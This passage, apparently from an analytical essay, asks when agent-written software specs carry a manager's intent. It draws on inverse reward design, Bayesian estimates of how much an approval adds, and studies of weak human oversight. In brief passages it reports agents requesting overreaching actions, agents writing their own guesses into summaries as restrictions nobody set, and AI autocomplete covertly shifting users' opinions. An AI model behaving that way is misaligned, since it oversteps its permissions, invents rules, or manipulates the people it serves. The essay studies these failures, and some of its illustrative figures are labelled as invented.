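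Software engineers use "intent" in a sense closest to Gabriel's expressed intentions, though they also include wishes that nobody has expressed. Gabriel also cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's point that intentions belong to plans that are typically partial. The manager can firmly intend a 30-minute limit and have no view on whether a page that refreshes itself counts as activity. An agent that writes the spec has to choose, and neither choice would match or violate anything the manager intends.

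### A written objective as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues asked how a machine should treat an objective that its designer may have got wrong. In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target. She writes a reward function, a formula for scoring routes, that favours short routes and penalises grass. She expects the robot to encounter only grass and dirt, but it later encounters lava. Her formula has no sensible score for lava, so the robot may drive into it.

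They propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about the true one:

P(true | written) ∝ P(written | true) × P(true)

P(true) is how likely the robot considered an objective before it saw Alice's formula. P(written | true), the likelihood, is the chance that Alice would write this formula if that objective were really hers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she tends to write rewards that work well in the setting she has in mind:

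P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β E[w* · φ(ξ)])

Here w̃ is the written reward, w* is the true one and M̃ is the setting Alice pictured. ξ is a route the robot would take there if it followed w̃, and φ(ξ) lists the route's features, such as how much grass it crosses. E averages over those routes. Alice is more likely to write w̃ if its routes score well under w*, and β measures how reliably she picks the better reward. If she had only two rewards to choose from, and the right one led to routes that scored Δ higher, she would write it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)). This probability is 50% when β is zero and 95% when βΔ is about 2.9.

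Alice pictured a setting without lava, so she would be equally likely to write her formula whether she hated lava or didn't mind it. The robot therefore can't learn from the formula how she feels about lava. It should remain uncertain, and either avoid lava or ask.

In simulations, the robot considered several objectives that could be the true one and chose the route with the best worst case. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. A robot this cautious would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be important. They chose the written rewards themselves or drew them at random, so the simulations don't show what mistakes real designers make. They note that their model leaves out systematic errors.

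*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) likens a prompt to the written objective and the user's unstated intent to the true one. Suppose the manager typed the session rule while thinking of savers at home. The same rule could have come from a manager who wanted 30 minutes everywhere or from one who wanted five minutes in libraries. An agent can then rely on the rule for home computers, but should ask about libraries. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains a system against a set of plausible objectives. A coding agent could similarly look for a design that is acceptable under every likely reading of the request.

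### What an approval adds

Alice wrote her own formula, but Lahiri describes people who use coding agents moving from author to supervisor, and sometimes to passive consumer. Reward design is changing in the same way. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes systems, such as Text2Reward and Eureka, in which language models write the reward functions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not consider the case where an agent writes the specification and a person approves it. The following extension of their formula to that case is an argument rather than a published result, and any percentage without a named source is invented.

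P(intent | draft, approval) ∝ P(approval | draft, intent) × P(draft | intent) × P(intent)

The middle factor, P(draft | intent), shows how much the draft depends on what the manager wants. If the agent copied the limit from old code, it would have written the same number whatever the manager wanted. The factor is then the same for every intent and cancels, so the approval is the only new evidence of what the manager wants.

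Suppose the manager is equally likely to want 30 or 60 minutes. If the manager writes "30 minutes", and makes a mistake 5% of the time, the chance that 30 is right is

(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.95

Now suppose the agent copies 30 from old code, and the manager approves 90% of right drafts and 80% of wrong ones. After an approval, the chance that 30 is right is

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53

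It would take about 25 such approvals, from people who make independent mistakes, to equal one limit that the manager wrote.

The difference is partly due to what the person could have done instead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to how people interpret speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually infers that not all of them are, because the speaker could have said "all". A manager who types 30 could have typed 20, 45 or 60, whereas one who clicks "approve" could only have clicked "reject" and may not know what the other options were.

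An approved draft can still deserve trust for reasons other than the approval. If the agent worked from the manager's notes and such drafts are right 80% of the time, approval raises the chance that this one is right to only about 82%, so nearly all the confidence comes from the agent's record.

Some measured approval rates are close to the invented ones. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had university students write a short proposal and then decide whether to accept each of eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four suggestions had deliberate flaws, such as a made-up theory with fake references. One group only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while another also had to write a reason.

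| What the person did | How often, if it was right | How often, if it was wrong | Chance that it is right, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the limit (invented figures) | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Approved the agent's limit (invented figures) | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Accepted a suggestion without giving a reason | 81% | 65% | 55% |
| Accepted a suggestion and gave a reason | 86% | 41% | 68% |

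Having to give a reason helped, even though many of the students' reasons were thin. They accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "it's reasonable". A short reason in a provenance record is therefore better evidence than a click to accept, but it is still fairly weak.

People also approve many actions that they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions that agents asked permission for. With equal numbers of proper and overreaching requests, only 60% to 71% of approved actions would be proper, even if participants approved every proper one.

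Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that 86% of 1,053 paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This suggests that they read plans more carefully than permission prompts, and a spec is more like a plan. However, a rejection rate doesn't show whether people reject the right plans, and Anthropic published these figures to support replacing manual approvals with an automatic check.

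Asking people to choose between alternatives should produce better evidence. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) had the designer compare reward functions. They selected each comparison to reveal as much as possible about the true reward function, much as TiCoder selects tests. Their method did substantially better than the original in their test environments. If the manager saw 30 and 60 side by side, wanted one of them, and picked the wrong one 10% of the time, the choice would be right with probability 0.9.

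### When a machine-written spec gains authority

These calculations treat intent as something that existed before the draft. A spec might also gain authority in another way, and there are at least three accounts of how this could happen:

- **Matching:** the spec matches an intent that already existed.
- **Formation:** a person formed the intent while reading the draft.
- **Ratification:** a person with the right to decide approved the spec.

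The accounts disagree about three awkward cases.

| Account | The manager approves without reading | A leading draft changes the manager's mind | The draft adds a requirement nobody had considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | The spec has authority only if it happens to match | It has none, because the manager wanted something else | It has none, because there was no intent to match |
| Formation | It has none, because the manager formed no intent | It has authority | It has authority once the manager understands and wants it |
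| Ratification | It has authority | It has authority | It has authority once the manager approves |

Approval without reading is the hardest case for ratification, and what the practitioners told interviewers about skimming their specs suggests it isn't rare. If a click is enough, the manager can authorize a 60-minute limit without ever seeing it. That may be a fair rule about responsibility, since someone who signs a contract unread usually has to honour it, but such an approval gives colleagues little reason to believe that anyone wants 60 minutes. If ratification counts only when the person has read and understood the statement, it is close to formation.

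A leading draft is a bigger problem for the formation account. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2025) found in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* that people's views moved towards those in an AI tool's autocomplete suggestions, mostly without their noticing. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and people who accepted no suggestions were also affected. A draft that calls 60 minutes "the standard limit" could influence a manager in the same way. The manager would then sincerely want 60 minutes, so under the formation account the draft would have authority.

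People may even fail to notice that a text reverses their own view. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate moral statements. They then reversed two of the statements with a hidden paper slip and asked participants to explain their ratings. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of their original view.

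A manager who asked for 30 minutes might likewise approve 60 and give a good reason for it. The parallel is loose, because the experiment used a magic trick on people's opinions rather than a spec review, and people with stronger views noticed the trick more often. The result is still a good reason to keep the manager's original words. The matching account requires them for comparison. Under the formation account, they would show that the manager's view had changed and that someone should ask why.

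Matching fails when nobody had considered the requirement. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, argue that people often make vague requests because they haven't yet formed an intent, so a clarifying question has nothing to bring out. They model a conversation as a growing set of wishes:

I₀ ⊆ I₁ ⊆ … ⊆ I_T

At each turn, the person can add a more specific wish if the assistant asks about it directly or shows an example. Someone who wants a poem about an animal may see one about a dog and realise they want the animal to be a pet. In simulated conversations about drawings, prompting one model to help users discover their intents lowered its discovery score from 45.6% to 40.0%, because it mainly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. The researchers had built the simulated users that way, so the result is weak evidence about people. But a study with 75 people found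 that a model trained with this method left users more satisfied and saved them time.

Kim and colleagues assume that an assistant can only reveal wishes that a person is already disposed to have. Their model therefore excludes the case where a machine-written draft leads the person to new ones. They acknowledge that real users may construct their intents entirely through the interaction, which gives the assistant more influence. A team that relies on the interaction to form its intent can't exclude that case.

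Machine-written drafts often reveal things that people care about. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026) had 26 people write 130 requirements for a programming tool, which GPT-4o then rewrote. Participants generally rated the rewrites closer to their intent than their own wording. They said that 43% of the rewrites added something important that they had not stated, while only 5% introduced errors. More experienced participants found six of the seven errors, so the less experienced ones may have missed some. The ratings also don't show whether people already wanted what was added or came to want it by reading a polished sentence.

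An agent can reduce this problem by presenting its additions as open questions. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes that AI systems produce rough drafts with comments that mark their uncertainties. For instance, an agent could show the manager the website with and without a warning that appears five minutes before logout. If the manager chooses the warning and can explain what it is for, there is good reason to treat it as the manager's intent, even if the manager formed that intent only a minute earlier.

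Without such a step, an agent's guess can become a rule that no person formed or ratified. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) studied summaries that agents write to continue their own work. The agents' instructions included the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Agents sometimes guessed that a particular action might need approval, then wrote the guess into their summaries as a restriction. In 46 of the 64 such restrictions the researchers traced, the agent's earlier reasoning had already connected approval with the action. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) points out that "shared authoring" may describe both a system that offers options to an undecided user and one that fills in missing details by itself, although the two support very different forms of intent. Labelling the warning "suggested by the agent, not yet decided" in the spec would show that the agent had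 filled in a detail and that the manager still had to choose.

### Human authors and shared systems

Human-written specs have many of the same faults. Business analysts have long drafted specs for clients, who may sign them without reading closely. The manager's request for "half an hour" was misleading before any agent read it. Human wording can also influence people's ideas. *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity* (2019) reports two experiments in which designers produced less original but more practical designs when researchers presented wishes as "requirements".

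Human authorship alone is not a good reason to trust a spec. Inverse reward design treats even a human-written objective as fallible evidence, and the calculation about approval also applies to an analyst's draft. However, if the analyst has interviewed the manager, the draft depends on the manager's answers and is therefore itself evidence of intent. The same is true of a draft by an agent that has questioned the manager. The writer's access to the intent therefore matters more than whether the writer is human. Agents still add a risk, because many teams use the same few models and may receive the same misreading.

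The objection that a shared system has no single intent is harder to answer. Gabriel's six targets mainly concern one person and one agent, and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that alignment research has tended to focus on a single operator. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user or other people as well. If the bank's fraud team and its disability support team want different limits, the spec has no shared intent to match, and they may form different intents from the same draft.

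Ratification handles this better than the other accounts, because the bank can give one person the right to decide after hearing both teams. But the savers, who bear the risk, will not have approved anything. Gabriel argues that where people hold different values, the task is to find fair principles they can all endorse on reflection. For the bank, this could mean asking savers what they need and restricting what the manager may approve. The manager could then choose between 20 and 30 minutes, but signing a time limit that leaves library users' accounts open to strangers would not make the spec authoritative.
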